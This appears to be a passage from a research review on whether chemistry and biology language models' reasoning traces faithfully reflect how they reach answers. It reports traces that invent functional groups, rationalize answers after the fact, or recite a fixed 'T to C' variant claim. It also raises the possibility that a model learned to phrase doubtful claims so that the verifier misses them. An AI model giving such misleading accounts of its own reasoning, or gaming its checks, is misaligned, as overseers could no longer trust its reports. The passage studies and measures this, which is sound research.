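ER stands for extrinsic reasoning fabrication, and κ is a fixed scale, 75 for writing molecules from descriptions and 60 for the other tasks. If a trace about aspirin mentions a carboxylic acid, an ester, a benzene ring and an amide, only the amide is unsupported, so u is 0.25. ER is then 75 × 0.25 = 18.75 if the task is writing the molecule from a description, and 60 × 0.25 = 15 for the same share of fabrications on a retrosynthesis problem. ER is therefore not a percentage, and scores on different tasks are not quite comparable. Fabricated claims about a molecule's class add a similar penalty.

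To test the extraction, one of the researchers reviewed 257 extracted claims without knowing which model had written them or what the program had decided, and confirmed 249 (96.9%). Nobody counted the claims the program missed. A trace could misdescribe a reaction mechanism, or name a group in words outside the library, and still count as clean.

### Correct molecules with invented chemistry

Average ER ranged from 7.6 to 26.4 across the four models, and even the best model fabricated about one claim in seven. In one case, Chem-R gave the correct molecule after a reasoning trace that described nitrogen atoms the molecule doesn't have.

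Chem-R gave the exact molecule on 41% of the 3,300 problems that supplied a description. In 28% of all responses, the molecule was exact and the trace had no fabrications, and in 13% the molecule was exact but the trace contained a fabrication. Fabrications appeared in 35% of all traces, including roughly 32% of those with exact answers and 37% of the others. Average ER was 6.4 for exact answers and 6.8 for the rest, and the correlation between ER and exactness was below 0.02 in magnitude. A fabrication in a trace, such as an invented amide, is therefore very weak evidence about whether the answer is right.

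The lenient standard may hide part of the difference. A wrong answer is a different molecule from the reference, so the claims have one more molecule they can match, which makes it slightly easier for a wrong response to count as clean.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, found a similar gap in larger general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their benchmark, ChemCoTBench-V2, a model fills in a template of named steps, such as identifying a scaffold (the molecule's core ring structure), and a program checks each entry. One task is to decide whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. On average across eight models, 86.9% of answers were correct, but only 29.9% of responses had every step match the reference. At least 57% of responses were therefore correct despite a mismatched step.

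Some of those mismatches may not be errors. A trace fails if even one entry is wrong, and the reference steps came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the correct answer when they wrote them. When models ranked reaction conditions, 99.4% of the traces passed the checks that need no reference, but only 11.6% agreed with the reference. Guo and colleagues say that many such responses are chemically plausible. The traces are also filled-in templates, which differ from what a model would write without one. The two studies have different weaknesses, but both find many correct answers alongside steps that fail a check.

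### Corrupting the trace and corrupting the question

A model can make a false claim in its trace and still answer correctly if the answer didn't depend on the claim. Li and colleagues tested for this dependence by replacing the functional groups named in a trace with wrong ones, for example changing "carboxylic acid" to "amide", and having the model write its answer again. They also made the same kind of change in the question for comparison, and replaced names in the trace with synonyms as a control.

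Of 4,950 responses that Chem-R had originally got right, 7% became wrong when the researchers corrupted the claims in the trace, compared with 2.3% when they substituted synonyms. The researchers had results for corrupting both the trace and the question for 669 correct responses. Corrupting the trace changed 34 of these answers (5.1%), while corrupting the question changed 276 (41.3%). Across the models and tasks they tested, corrupting the trace changed 1% to 11% of answers, and corrupting the question changed 16% to 78%.

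They also measured how much each change lowered the probability of the original answer. Corrupting one claim in the trace lowered Chem-R's log-probability by an average of 0.0007 per answer token, compared with 0.20 for corrupting the question. For a 40-token answer, the first drop makes the whole answer about 3% less likely, and the second makes it about 3,000 times less likely.

A question that says "amide" instead of "carboxylic acid" describes a different molecule, so a careful model should change its answer, but the experiment counts that change as an error. The comparison still shows that Chem-R gets its information about functional groups from the question and makes little use of what it has since written about them.

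The model might disregard the corrupted claims only because they are false. A corrupted claim contradicts the question, and in Kang and colleagues' additions, a model often ignored an altered number when an intact copy remained nearby. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by separating claims that repeat the question from claims the model had derived. Corrupting derived claims had just as little effect, with drops of 0.0004 to 0.0013 per token, but the model could still have worked out the right group again from the question. Resampling the steps would avoid introducing a contradiction, and nobody seems to have tried it on these traces.

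The trace as a whole matters much more than the claims do. When Li and colleagues replaced the trace with one for another molecule, about 30% of the correct answers became wrong.

### Drafts of the molecule

Many of Chem-R's traces contain fragments of SMILES. A trace about aspirin might include c1ccccc1C(=O)O, the ring with its acid group, before the full molecule. Li and colleagues took correct responses containing such a fragment and changed only the fragment, replacing it with a valid SMILES string for a wrong structure. This made 11.4% of Chem-R's answers wrong, compared with 5.7% when they corrupted the functional-group claims in the same responses.

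The difference was larger in Chem-R-Faithful, a version of Chem-R that the researchers trained further to avoid fabrications. In that version, corrupting the draft made 31.9% of answers wrong, while corrupting the claims made 1.8% wrong. In both models, a wrong draft harmed accuracy more than a placeholder did, so the draft's content influenced the answer.

Copying a finished answer from the draft does not seem to explain these results. The complete answer appears in 14% of Chem-R's traces and 22% of Chem-R-Faithful's, but the results hardly changed, at 11.5% and 34.6%, when Li and colleagues kept only traces with partial drafts.

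So a model's answer can depend on its SMILES draft, although nearly nine in ten of Chem-R's answers survived a wrong one. The models may have detected and corrected the error, as models in the mathematical experiments often did. The experiment also lacks an equivalent of the synonym control. Replacing a draft with a different SMILES string for the same structure would show how much of the effect comes from the unfamiliar characters alone.

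### Which words the answer is sensitive to

Altering drafts shows nothing about a model that seldom writes them. To compare models, Li and colleagues used saliency, a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the answer is to each token. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. If eⱼ is the embedding of token j in the trace T, x is the question and A is the answer, the saliency of the token is

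sⱼ = | eⱼ · ∇ log P(A | x, T) |

where the gradient ∇ gives the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with each number in eⱼ. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, 2 and 1, and the gradients are 0.3 and −0.1. The saliency is |2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1| = 0.5, which estimates how much the log-probability would change if the embedding shrank to zero. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, notes that multiplying the gradient by the input may reduce noise.

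Li and colleagues then divided each token type's share of the total saliency by its share of the tokens. If SMILES fragments make up 10% of a trace and hold 25% of the saliency, they score 2.5, compared with 1 for an average token.

| Model | Saliency of SMILES fragments | Answers made wrong by a corrupted draft | Answers made wrong by corrupted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 2.5 | 11.4% | 5.7% |
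| Chem-R-Faithful | 3.2 | 31.9% | 1.8% |
| ether-0 | 1.6 | – | – |
| ChemDFM-R | 1.2 | 7.3% | – |

Functional-group words scored below 1 in all four models. Some of the preference for SMILES may arise because the answer to most of these tasks is itself a SMILES string, so the models can easily copy from similar strings in the trace.

ChemDFM-R wrote a SMILES draft in only 8% of its correct traces, and SMILES fragments accounted for 1% of its total saliency. Its answers seemed more sensitive to words about scaffolds, numbered positions and parts of chemical names. Li and colleagues conclude that each model has its own kind of scratchpad. For ChemDFM-R this is still a guess, because their token categories do not separate those cues cleanly and they did not alter the cues. They use ChemDFM-R as a negative control for the importance of drafts, but its 7.3% is not far below Chem-R's 11.4%. The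 two models differ mainly in how often they write a draft.

The evidence on ether-0 is limited to saliency and attention, so the causal evidence on drafts comes almost entirely from Chem-R and its descendant.

### Why rewarding answers leaves the claims alone

Chem-R's fabrications predate its chemistry training. Its base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fabricated 34.7% of its claims on these tasks. Training on examples of chemical reasoning lowered the figure to 22.1%. Reinforcement learning on answers, which produced the released Chem-R, left it nearly unchanged at 22.6%.

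*Chem-R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a larger teacher model wrote the training examples after being given the functional groups and the final answer. The researchers then removed the answer and kept a trace only if the teacher could recover the answer from it. This ensures that each trace leads to the right molecule. But the teacher wrote the traces to reach an answer it already had, so Chem-R learned to reason from a kind of post-hoc rationalization.

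Li and colleagues give a short argument for why the reinforcement learning did not help. Let π be the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it writes each trace T and answer A, and let y be the correct answer. A reward on answers alone has the expected value

J(π) = E[r(A, y)]

The reward does not depend on the trace T. Suppose two models give the same answers to every question with the same probabilities, but one describes aspirin correctly in its trace and the other always adds an amide group, which aspirin does not contain. Both receive the same reward, so nothing in training favors the accurate description.

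Rewarding correct answers would indirectly favor true claims if those claims helped a model find the right molecule. The corruption experiments suggest that they help very little, because the model can get from the question to the molecule without them. The same argument applies to ether-0, which Narayanan, Bou and colleagues trained on 640,730 problems (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025). Its reward was essentially a format score multiplied by an answer score. A language model filtered out poor reasoning between two stages of training, but that is a much looser check than searching the molecular graph.

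A model rewarded for its answers may stop writing out its reasoning. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026, *LatentChem*) built a chemistry model that can compute a series of hidden vectors before it writes anything. After training it on worked examples, they rewarded it for correct format, valid output and correct answers, with no bonus for brevity. On most tasks it stopped writing steps and, after computing its vectors, typically wrote only a single period or colon before the answer. It also did better than a version that wrote out its reasoning, winning 59.88% of non-tied comparisons on one benchmark. Ye and colleagues concluded that the reasoning had moved into the vectors, and found that replacing the early vectors with noise tended to lower performance.

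Lu, Li and Bian (2026) doubted this in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*. They gave the model the vectors it had computed for a different molecule. On six tasks that involve improving a molecule, its scores were 94.5% to 103.3% of the originals, and 87% to 93% of the molecules it wrote were identical to before. A fixed set of vectors, averaged over 40 other molecules, worked about as well. Probes could read a molecule's number of rings from the vectors, but could read it more easily from the model's initial representation of the molecule.

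Removing the vectors lowered the score on six of the seven tasks, most of all on describing molecules, where it fell from 0.156 to 0.061. On two of the tasks that involve improving a molecule, the model kept only 57.5% and 75.5% of its score. Its molecule descriptions were about as long as before, but it had gone back to writing out steps, and only the text inside the answer is scored. Lu and colleagues conclude that the vectors act mostly like a prompt to answer directly.

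The main tests of LatentChem kept a representation of the molecule that the vectors had already helped to refine, so some information could have reached the answer through it. With the unrefined representation and the fixed vectors, the model still answered directly and described molecules about as well. By contrast, giving Chem-R another molecule's written trace made about 30% of its correct answers wrong, so its text carries problem-specific information that LatentChem's vectors apparently do not need to carry.

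### Rewarding claims that match the molecule

Li and colleagues then put the trace into the reward. Starting from the released Chem-R, they trained on 80,000 problems with

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer (only if ER = 0) + 0.4 × (1 − H/100) + 0.2 × G

H is an overall error score from 0 to 100, in which ER has a weight of 0.25. G rewards naming groups that are really there. With v verified and f fabricated groups, it is

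G = 2 × min(v, 5)/5 × v/(v + f)

If the aspirin trace with three true claims and an invented amide has the correct format and answer and no other errors, H is about 4.7 and G is 0.9. The answer scores 0 because of the amide, and the total is 0.1 + 0 + 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.66. Without the amide, G rises to 1.2 and the total to 1.14. G also keeps the model from making no claims just to avoid fabrications.

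The resulting model, Chem-R-Faithful, fabricated 4.3% of its claims, down from 22.6%. Average ER fell from 6.7 to 1.8 for writing molecules from descriptions and from 15.1 to 0.8 for retrosynthesis, with no measurable loss in performance. Between 84% and 91% of its traces were clean, depending on the type of task.

This was a single training run on one model. The same program produced both the reward and the scores, so the model may partly have learned to phrase doubtful claims in ways the program doesn't detect. Having chemists judge a fresh set of claims would help settle this.

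The name "Chem-R-Faithful" is also misleading, because the training rewarded grounded claims rather than faithful ones. Corrupting the verbal claims changed 1.8% of its answers, compared with 5.7% of Chem-R's. Its statements about functional groups were more accurate than Chem-R's but, if anything, less connected to its answers.

One reason may be a new shortcut, in which the model writes down its molecule early, reads the functional groups off it, and describes them correctly. Every claim then passes the check, but the claims describe a choice the model has already made. Li and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend monitoring for it. The share of responses with the complete answer in the trace rose from 14% to 22%, but the shortcut can't explain everything, because most traces with a draft still contained only part of the answer.

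In materials science, *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-aware Rejection Sampling* (2025) applied a similar idea to selecting training examples. It favored a teacher model's traces that were consistent with basic physics and numerically close to the target, rather than keeping every trace with an acceptable answer. The student model's predictions became more accurate and violated physics less often. As with Chem-R-Faithful, this improves grounding but not necessarily faithfulness.

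### Making the steps produce the answer

Another approach is to have a program build the answer from the model's steps. In *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026), a follow-up by two members of the Chem-R-Faithful team, the model writes operations such as "attach this group to atom 5" or "check that there are 25 carbons". A program based on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, applies each operation to a stored molecule. It rejects operations that break chemical rules, for instance by giving a carbon atom five bonds. The answer is whatever molecule the accepted operations have built, so it depends on the written steps by design.

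Qwen3.6-27B did better on all 12 tasks when it had up to eight chances to revise a rejected trace than it did with ordinary written reasoning. Its success rate rose from 42.0% to 88.8% at writing molecules with a required number of atoms, and from 18.1% to 33.1% at writing molecules from descriptions. Extra attempts account for part of these gains, since the rates were 61.4% and 25.3% with a single attempt and no feedback.

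The checks cover only what the model declares, so a trace can pass every check and still lead to the wrong molecule. On the 3,300 descriptions, the program accepted 79.0% of the traces. Of these, 1,075 gave the right molecule and 1,533 a wrong one. In one case the model first proposed the correct salt, which failed a check because its two ions are not bonded to each other. The model then dropped the chloride ion and the line that required it, and the program accepted the rest.

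MolLean also allows the shortcut seen in Chem-R-Faithful. One of its operations lets the model propose a complete molecule in a single step, and the instructions for the atom-counting task recommend this as the fastest route. If the model proposes a finished molecule and then counts its atoms, the trace is fully verified but doesn't show how the model arrived at the molecule.

### Longer investigations

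Laboratory chemists have to change their approach when a result contradicts their hypothesis. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI agents do this, using more than 25,000 runs. The tasks included identifying the ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and simulating materials. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since surpassed.

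Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the traces with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief, and marked which steps drew on which. In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

These labels describe the text, and a result that never reappears there may still have influenced the next action through the activations. The researchers also intervened on the traces by starting new runs with steps copied from successful ones. In simpler computational work, one or two copied steps were enough to improve performance. When the task was to identify ions or work out structures, early steps didn't help, and the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. Those copied steps already contained most of the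 evidence and inferences, so we can't conclude much from the gain about whether the agents could have used the early results to plan what to do next.

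## Biology models and the sequences they are given

Chem-R reads molecules as SMILES strings, the same text a chemist would see. Several recent biology models instead receive a stretch of DNA, a protein or a cell as lists of numbers that another network has computed, along with ordinary text about it. These models may then answer correctly from the text alone, even if the trace describes the sequence in detail.

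Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, tested six such models by changing one input at a time, putting contradictory inputs into the same prompt, checking whether the numbers the language model receives contain the answer, and comparing the written reasoning with the inputs.

### How DNA enters BioReason

*BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) joins the language model Qwen3 to Evo 2, a large model of DNA. The main task is to name the disease that a genetic variant contributes to. The 1,449 questions cover 37 diseases and come from KEGG, a database of molecular pathways. Each question includes two DNA sequences, a reference and a variant, which usually differ by one to three bases out of several thousand. The accompanying text includes the chromosome, a diagram of the pathway with the variant gene starred,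 short descriptions of the genes, and a question that names the gene. In one example, the gene is FUS and the answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

Evo 2 reads each stretch of DNA and produces a list of numbers eⱼ for each position j. A linear layer P, which training adjusts, converts this list to the length that Qwen3 uses for its own tokens:

e′ⱼ = P eⱼ

In the version that Fang and colleagues tested, eⱼ has 1,920 numbers and e′ⱼ has 2,048. The converted lists replace 2,048 tokens for the reference and another 2,048 for the variant, and the text follows them. Qwen3 processes everything as one sequence. Evo 2 does not change during training.

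BioReason learned to write its reasoning traces from examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These examples averaged about 300 words and led from the variant through the pathway to the disease. Fallahpour and colleagues present BioReason's traces as an account of the model's decisions. In the example they showcase, BioReason identifies a C-to-G substitution in the gene PFN1, reasons in ten steps through a faulty protein and disrupted transport in nerve cells, and correctly names ALS as the disease.

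The combined model scored 97.2%, compared with 93.5% for the same language model without Evo 2 and 88.3% for Evo 2 with a simple classifier. (The abstract of the later conference version of *BioReason* gives the improvement as from 86% to 98%, instead of from 88% to 97%.) The lead over the language model alone is about 11 of the 290 test questions. It may not come from the content of the DNA, because the language model alone had to read the sequences as thousands of plain letters, which could have handicapped it.

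Fallahpour and colleagues did not release their trained models, so Fang and colleagues used versions that Fesser, Zhang and colleagues had retrained for *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026). The main version combines a small Evo 2 model with Qwen3-1.7B. It was fine-tuned on example traces and then trained with reinforcement learning.

### Shuffling the DNA

In the first test, Fang and colleagues randomly shuffled the bases in both sequences, ran Evo 2 again, and gave BioReason the new representations with the original text. Accuracy was 0.847 with both the real and the shuffled DNA.

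The DNA did affect some answers. Shuffling changed 101 of the 1,449 (7.0%), while repeating the identical prompt changed none. Of these 101 answers, 35 went from right to wrong, 36 went from wrong to right, and 30 went from one wrong disease to another. The net effect on accuracy is

(36 − 35) / 1,449 = 0.0007

The DNA sequence slightly affects BioReason's answers but doesn't make them more accurate. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the sequence has no effect, while counting only changed answers would have suggested that the model uses it.

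Hiding the gene's name reduced accuracy the most. A table listing the most common disease for each gene in the training set gives the right answer to 93.2% of the test questions, so a model can do very well on this task without using any DNA sequence.

Most of the 1,449 questions come from the training set, and a model may depend less on its inputs when it has memorized the question. But a separately trained version gave a similar result on 145 held-out questions, where shuffling lowered accuracy by only 0.002.

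Shuffling a sequence preserves its length and the proportions of the four bases, so it can't show whether BioReason relies on either. It also produces DNA unlike anything in nature, and Evo 2's representation of that DNA may be unlike anything BioReason was trained on, so a change in the answer could be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

### Combining DNA from one case with text from another

An evidence conflict avoids strange input by pairing DNA from one real case with text from another, so only the combination is artificial. Suppose case A is a variant of FUS that contributes to ALS, and case B is a variant of another gene that contributes to a different disease. The experimenter gives BioReason the DNA from A with the text from B and checks which disease it predicts.

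Fang and colleagues built 1,216 cases with conflicting inputs from questions that BioReason had answered correctly when the inputs matched. BioReason gave the disease that fit the text in 97.9% of these cases.

This tests which input the model relies on when the text and the DNA conflict. A person given a clear statement about one gene and a long string of bases from another might also trust the statement, but still consult the bases when the statement left the answer open. Questions that the text cannot settle are therefore more revealing. In 165 of the 1,449 questions, the same text appears with different DNA and different diseases, so no rule based on the text alone can answer them all correctly.

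Fang and colleagues used these 165 questions to compare 42 versions of BioReason that differed in size and training. The more accurate versions did not consistently benefit more from the real DNA. In one comparison of fine-tuning settings, accuracy on these questions was about 42% to 58%, lower than the 70.8% that would have come from always naming the disease that most often goes with the text.

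### Whether the DNA representation contains the answer

BioReason might make no use of the DNA because Evo 2's representation contains nothing useful about the disease. To test this, Fang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the disease on the same 165 questions. They averaged the representation over all 2,048 positions of each sequence and joined the two averages for each pair. They kept questions about the same pair together when splitting the data, so that memorizing pairs in training could not raise a probe's test accuracy.

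The probes reached 73.6% on Evo 2's output and 73.5% on the converted representation that Qwen3 receives, compared with 70.8% for the text-only rule. The linear layer therefore seems to preserve the relevant information, and any failure to use it occurs inside the language model.

The 2.8-point lead amounts to about five of the 165 questions. It also depends on a single gene, PRNP, which accounts for 98 of them. The probe scored 85.5% on those 98 and only about 56% on the other 67. The result is fairly good evidence that Evo 2's representation can distinguish between the diseases that different PRNP variants cause, but weak evidence that it can do the same for the other genes. The probe did worse with the text added than with Evo 2 alone, perhaps because there were so few examples.

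Even for PRNP, the probe shows only that the information is present. The probe was trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction and received the averaged numbers directly. Qwen3 has to find the same pattern across thousands of positions, while its training rewards answers that it can mostly get from the gene's name. Similarly, a probe on the shape-counting model could read a total from positions that no longer affected the answer.

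### What BioReason writes about the DNA

BioReason's traces usually begin with the base that changed, its position on the chromosome, and the gene it is in, followed by reasoning that leads from the gene to a disease. Fang and colleagues compared the change described in each trace with the actual change for the 145 held-out questions, 111 of which involve a single-base substitution.

In all 145 traces, the reinforcement-learned version wrote that the variant was a T-to-C substitution, and it did the same when the DNA was shuffled. This description was correct for 7.2% of the substitutions and for none of the other 34 variants, which are deletions, insertions or changes to several bases.

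The earlier version, which was only fine-tuned, sometimes changed its claim when the DNA changed, but it was right even less often, on 3.6% of the substitutions. As with Chem-R's invented functional groups, rewarding correct answers does not favor true statements about the input. Similarly, BioReason cannot read the coordinate from the text, because the prompt never gives the DNA's position on the chromosome.

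The evidence suggests that "T to C" is a standard opening in these traces, though a biologist reading one would probably take it as the observation on which the rest depends. The later steps may be more faithful, because they start from the gene and the answer does depend on the gene's name. But Fang and colleagues did not edit the traces, so we don't know which steps, if any, affect the answer.

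These results show that a plausible ten-step trace ending in the right disease is no evidence that the model has read the variant from the DNA. They come from retrained models and do not show that the C-to-G claim in Fallahpour and colleagues' PFN1 example is false.

### BioReason-Pro and predicted protein functions

*BioReason-Pro* (Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to proteins. Its model is trained to predict a protein's functions as terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary with terms such as "DNA binding". The model receives a representation of the protein from ESM3, a protein model, and text from two other sources. Some of the text comes from InterPro, a database of protein families and of the domains (functional parts) that proteins contain. The rest is a list of GO terms that a separate model, GO-GPT, has already predicted from the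 protein's sequence, so the input includes a first draft of the answer.

The score combines precision P, the share of predicted terms that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct terms that the model predicts:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model predicts 10 terms for a protein that has 16, and 8 of the predictions are correct, then precision (P) is 0.8, recall (R) is 0.5 and the F score is about 0.62. The researchers report the highest F score over all confidence thresholds, with more weight on rare terms.

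Across 14,102 human proteins, BioReason-Pro scored 0.855 with the real ESM3 representation and 0.856 with one computed from a shuffled protein. On 91 proteins that entered the database after the model's release, the scores were 0.685 and 0.682. Shuffling changed the predicted terms for 46.8% of the human proteins, usually slightly. It improved the prediction for 1,575 proteins and worsened it for 1,527.

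BioReason-Pro's answers may still depend on the protein's sequence, because Fang and colleagues shuffled only the copy that went to ESM3. GO-GPT worked from the real sequence and passed information about it to BioReason-Pro as text. BioReason-Pro adds little to that text on this measure. In Fallahpour and colleagues' own tests, GO-GPT scored 0.65 in a single run and BioReason-Pro 0.66.

To create conflicting evidence, Fang and colleagues paired proteins from the same family that differ in one property, such as whether they bind DNA. When the GO-GPT text came from one protein and everything else from the other, BioReason-Pro followed GO-GPT in 99.7% of 378 conflicts. Some proteins may lack a GO term only because nobody has tested for it, so the researchers built another 106 conflicts from proteins that an experiment had shown to lack the function. The model followed the combined GO-GPT and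 InterPro text over ESM3 in 98.1% of these.

The table shows how well probes and BioReason-Pro itself distinguished proteins that have each property from proteins in the same family that lack it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property | Probe on ESM3 output | Probe on converted representation | BioReason-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Delivery to particular parts of the cell | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
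| DNA binding | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

There is strong evidence that the language model left information about DNA binding unused. For enzyme activity, the probe on the representation that the language model receives did slightly worse than BioReason-Pro, so the representation may have contained little useful information that the model didn't use.

Fang and colleagues examined the traces from 53 conflicts in which only the InterPro text came from the second protein and that text implied a function the first protein is not known to have. Every trace repeated the second protein's InterPro entries, and 23 also stated the implied function in wording not copied from the entries. None of the 53 final lists of GO terms included that function. For example, one trace describes a DNA-recognition module, but the list that follows has no DNA-binding term.

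A careful biologist might also mention a piece of evidence and then reject it. Fang and colleagues' search for fixed phrases may also have counted traces that argued against the function. But readers who saw only the reasoning in these 23 cases would often expect a different prediction from the one the model made, much as the carbon-14 trace would mislead someone using it to predict the model's next answer.

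Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding*. In their training experiments, reinforcement learning on written reasoning about proteins mainly strengthened superficial keyword patterns and added no new biological knowledge.

### Attention as evidence that a model used the protein

Fallahpour and colleagues offer contrary evidence. They searched BioReason-Pro's output for specific predictions they could check against known structures, and found one about eEFSec, a protein that helps insert the rare amino acid selenocysteine into other proteins. The version of the model trained with fine-tuning alone correctly named eEFSec's partner, SBP2, although the prompt listed no interactions. Just before it wrote the name, the model's attention to the protein was concentrated on one domain, especially the residues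 (amino acids) that touch a piece of RNA in the known structure of the complex. In its announcement of *BioReason-Pro* (2026), Arc Institute concluded that the model was "looking at the right evidence".

The pattern is striking, but attention and influence can differ, as Bogdan and colleagues found for the sentences of a mathematical trace. The text in the prompt also identified two domains of eEFSec as specific to selenocysteine, and a model with some knowledge of the literature could infer SBP2 from that. A direct test would be to recompute the ESM3 representation from a shuffled sequence and check whether the model still names SBP2.

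Both sets of results could be right. Fang and colleagues scored lists of GO terms, where GO-GPT's draft is hard to improve on. BioReason-Pro might rely more on ESM3 when it proposes a binding partner, but a single example chosen from many outputs can't show how often that happens.

### Cell2Sentence-Scale and its ribosomal genes

Cell2Sentence-Scale (C2S-Scale) identifies a cell's type from a "gene sentence", a list of up to 1,000 gene names ordered from most to least active. Its answers depend on relevant evidence that its explanations mostly leave out.

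The most informative genes, called differentially expressed genes, are much more active in one cell type than in others. When Fang and colleagues removed all of them from the list, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 0.446 to 0.127. When they removed the same number of other genes with similar activity, it stayed at 0.446. This is a better control than a shuffle because both lists are equally long and look equally natural. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, 0.140 against 0.363.

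C2S-Scale does not normally give reasons for its answers, so the researchers asked the larger model to name the cell type and then the genes that supported its choice. It listed about 65 genes per cell. Depending on the data set, 94% to 99% of these were in the gene sentence. But 63% to 85% were genes for ribosomal proteins, which nearly every cell needs, so they are weak evidence of cell type.

Only 10.6% of the listed genes were differentially expressed in the correct cell type, compared with 16.2% for genes drawn at random from the same sentence. Explicitly asking for marker genes or telling the model to leave out ribosomal ones hardly helped. Putting the genes in random order lowered the share of ribosomal genes by only 6.6 percentage points, so the model does not simply copy the first genes it is given.

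The first few genes are more informative. When the model named the right cell type, 35.2% of its first five genes were differentially expressed in that type, against 19.9% for a random draw. In the 452 cases where it named a wrong type that was present in the data, 24.2% of its first five genes were differentially expressed in the wrong type, against 13.7% in the right one. This could be post-hoc rationalization, or an accurate account of a mistake if those genes misled the model. Removing them from the gene sentence and asking again would help distinguish the two.

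### The models that use their inputs

Three other models also depended on their biological inputs. ChatNT answers yes-or-no questions about DNA, such as whether a sequence contains a splice site (a point where a cell cuts and rejoins RNA). Prot2Text-V2 writes descriptions of proteins. CellWhisperer answers questions about cells from a numerical representation of their gene activity.

| Model | Biological input tested | Score with intact / shuffled input | Source followed in conflicts |
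|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | DNA, through Evo 2 | 0.847 / 0.847 | Text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro | Protein, through ESM3 | 0.855 / 0.856 | GO-GPT text, 99.7% |
| ChatNT (splice donor sites) | DNA, through Nucleotide Transformer | 0.988 / 0.502 | – |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Protein, through ESM2 | Falls by 0.177 without other text | Protein, 97.0% |
| C2S-Scale 27B | Gene sentence | 0.446 / 0.351 | Gene sentence, 93.7% |
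| CellWhisperer (one immune data set) | Cell, through Geneformer | 0.98 / 0.53 | Cell, 96.1% |

The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row. The fall in ChatNT's score shows that its answers depend on the DNA, but it doesn't show that shuffling made them worse. The original answer is yes for half of the questions, and a shuffled sequence probably no longer contains a splice site. A model that correctly answered no to every shuffled sequence would therefore score about 0.5 against the original labels.

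Fang and colleagues noticed that the split matches a difference in training. During training, BioReason and BioReason-Pro always had text that was usually enough to predict the answer. ChatNT, CellWhisperer and C2S-Scale had no such text. Prot2Text-V2 did, but its training replaced the protein's name and organism with "unknown", each independently 80% of the time, so both were hidden in about 64% of examples. When the text is often hidden, training rewards a model for using the protein sequence.

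They call this only an observation, because the six models also differ in architecture, task and size. BioReason and BioReason-Pro are also the only two that write a reasoning trace before they answer, so the comparison can't rule out that the trace contributes.

Some of Fallahpour and colleagues' earlier results on BioReason support the explanation from training text. In another task, the model had to judge whether a genetic variant was harmful, and the text gave little more than the gene and chromosome. All the test variants were on a chromosome left out of training, so the model could not have memorized which of their genes tend to have harmful variants. Accuracy was 49.0% for the language model alone, 70.1% for Evo 2 alone and 80.2% for the two together. The same architecture can apparently use Evo 2 when the text is not enough, though nobody has run the shuffling test on that task.

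### Training BioReason to read the changed bases

Fang and colleagues tried to make BioReason pay attention to the DNA. Its original training traces named the changed bases in 865 of 1,159 cases, but that was a few characters in a text of about 2,200, and getting them wrong cost the model little. They replaced the whole trace with one line that gives the position, the old base and the new one, followed by the disease. They also gave the important part extra weight:

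loss = loss on the whole response + 5 × loss on the edit and the disease

The edit was always at the same position in the input, so the model did not have to search for it. The researchers trained three copies with 257 bases of DNA around the edit and three with 2,048, and compared them with models trained on the usual traces. The table gives averages over each set of three copies on the 145 held-out questions.

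| Training | Changed bases correct: intact / shuffled DNA | Disease correct, intact DNA | Loss in disease accuracy from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual traces, 2,048 bases | 8.0% / 7.5% | 90.1% | 0.2 points |
| Edit line, 257 bases | 67.1% / 12.2% | 97.0% | 2.1 points |
| Edit line, 2,048 bases | 53.1% / 9.9% | 98.4% | 2.8 points |

The new models' statements about the bases clearly depend on the DNA. When given DNA from a different question, the 257-base models named that other question's edit 46.7% of the time. Their disease predictions depend very little on the DNA, since a loss of 2.1 points is about three questions. Disease accuracy rose, but most of the gain remained when the DNA was shuffled, so that part must have another cause, such as the shorter training target.

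Disease prediction left little room to measure a benefit from the DNA, because naming the most common disease for each gene already answers all but 12 of the 145 questions correctly (91.7%). The same training might help more on a task where the text is less informative.

More seriously, the models may not have learned to read the bases at all. Of the 145 held-out questions, 135 use a pair of sequences that also occurs in training with different text. The researchers added the validation questions and scored familiar and new sequences separately. The 257-base models named the edit correctly for 69.1% of the familiar sequences and 14.8% of the new ones, where always answering "T to C" would score 11.1%. The models had probably learned to recognize particular sequences and recall their edits, as in the memorized carbon-14 exercise.

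Shuffling the DNA sequence or pairing it with conflicting evidence cannot show whether a model reads the bases or recognizes a familiar sequence, because the model would respond to the DNA the same way in either case. Distinguishing the two requires sequences that are absent from training.

### Features inside the biological models

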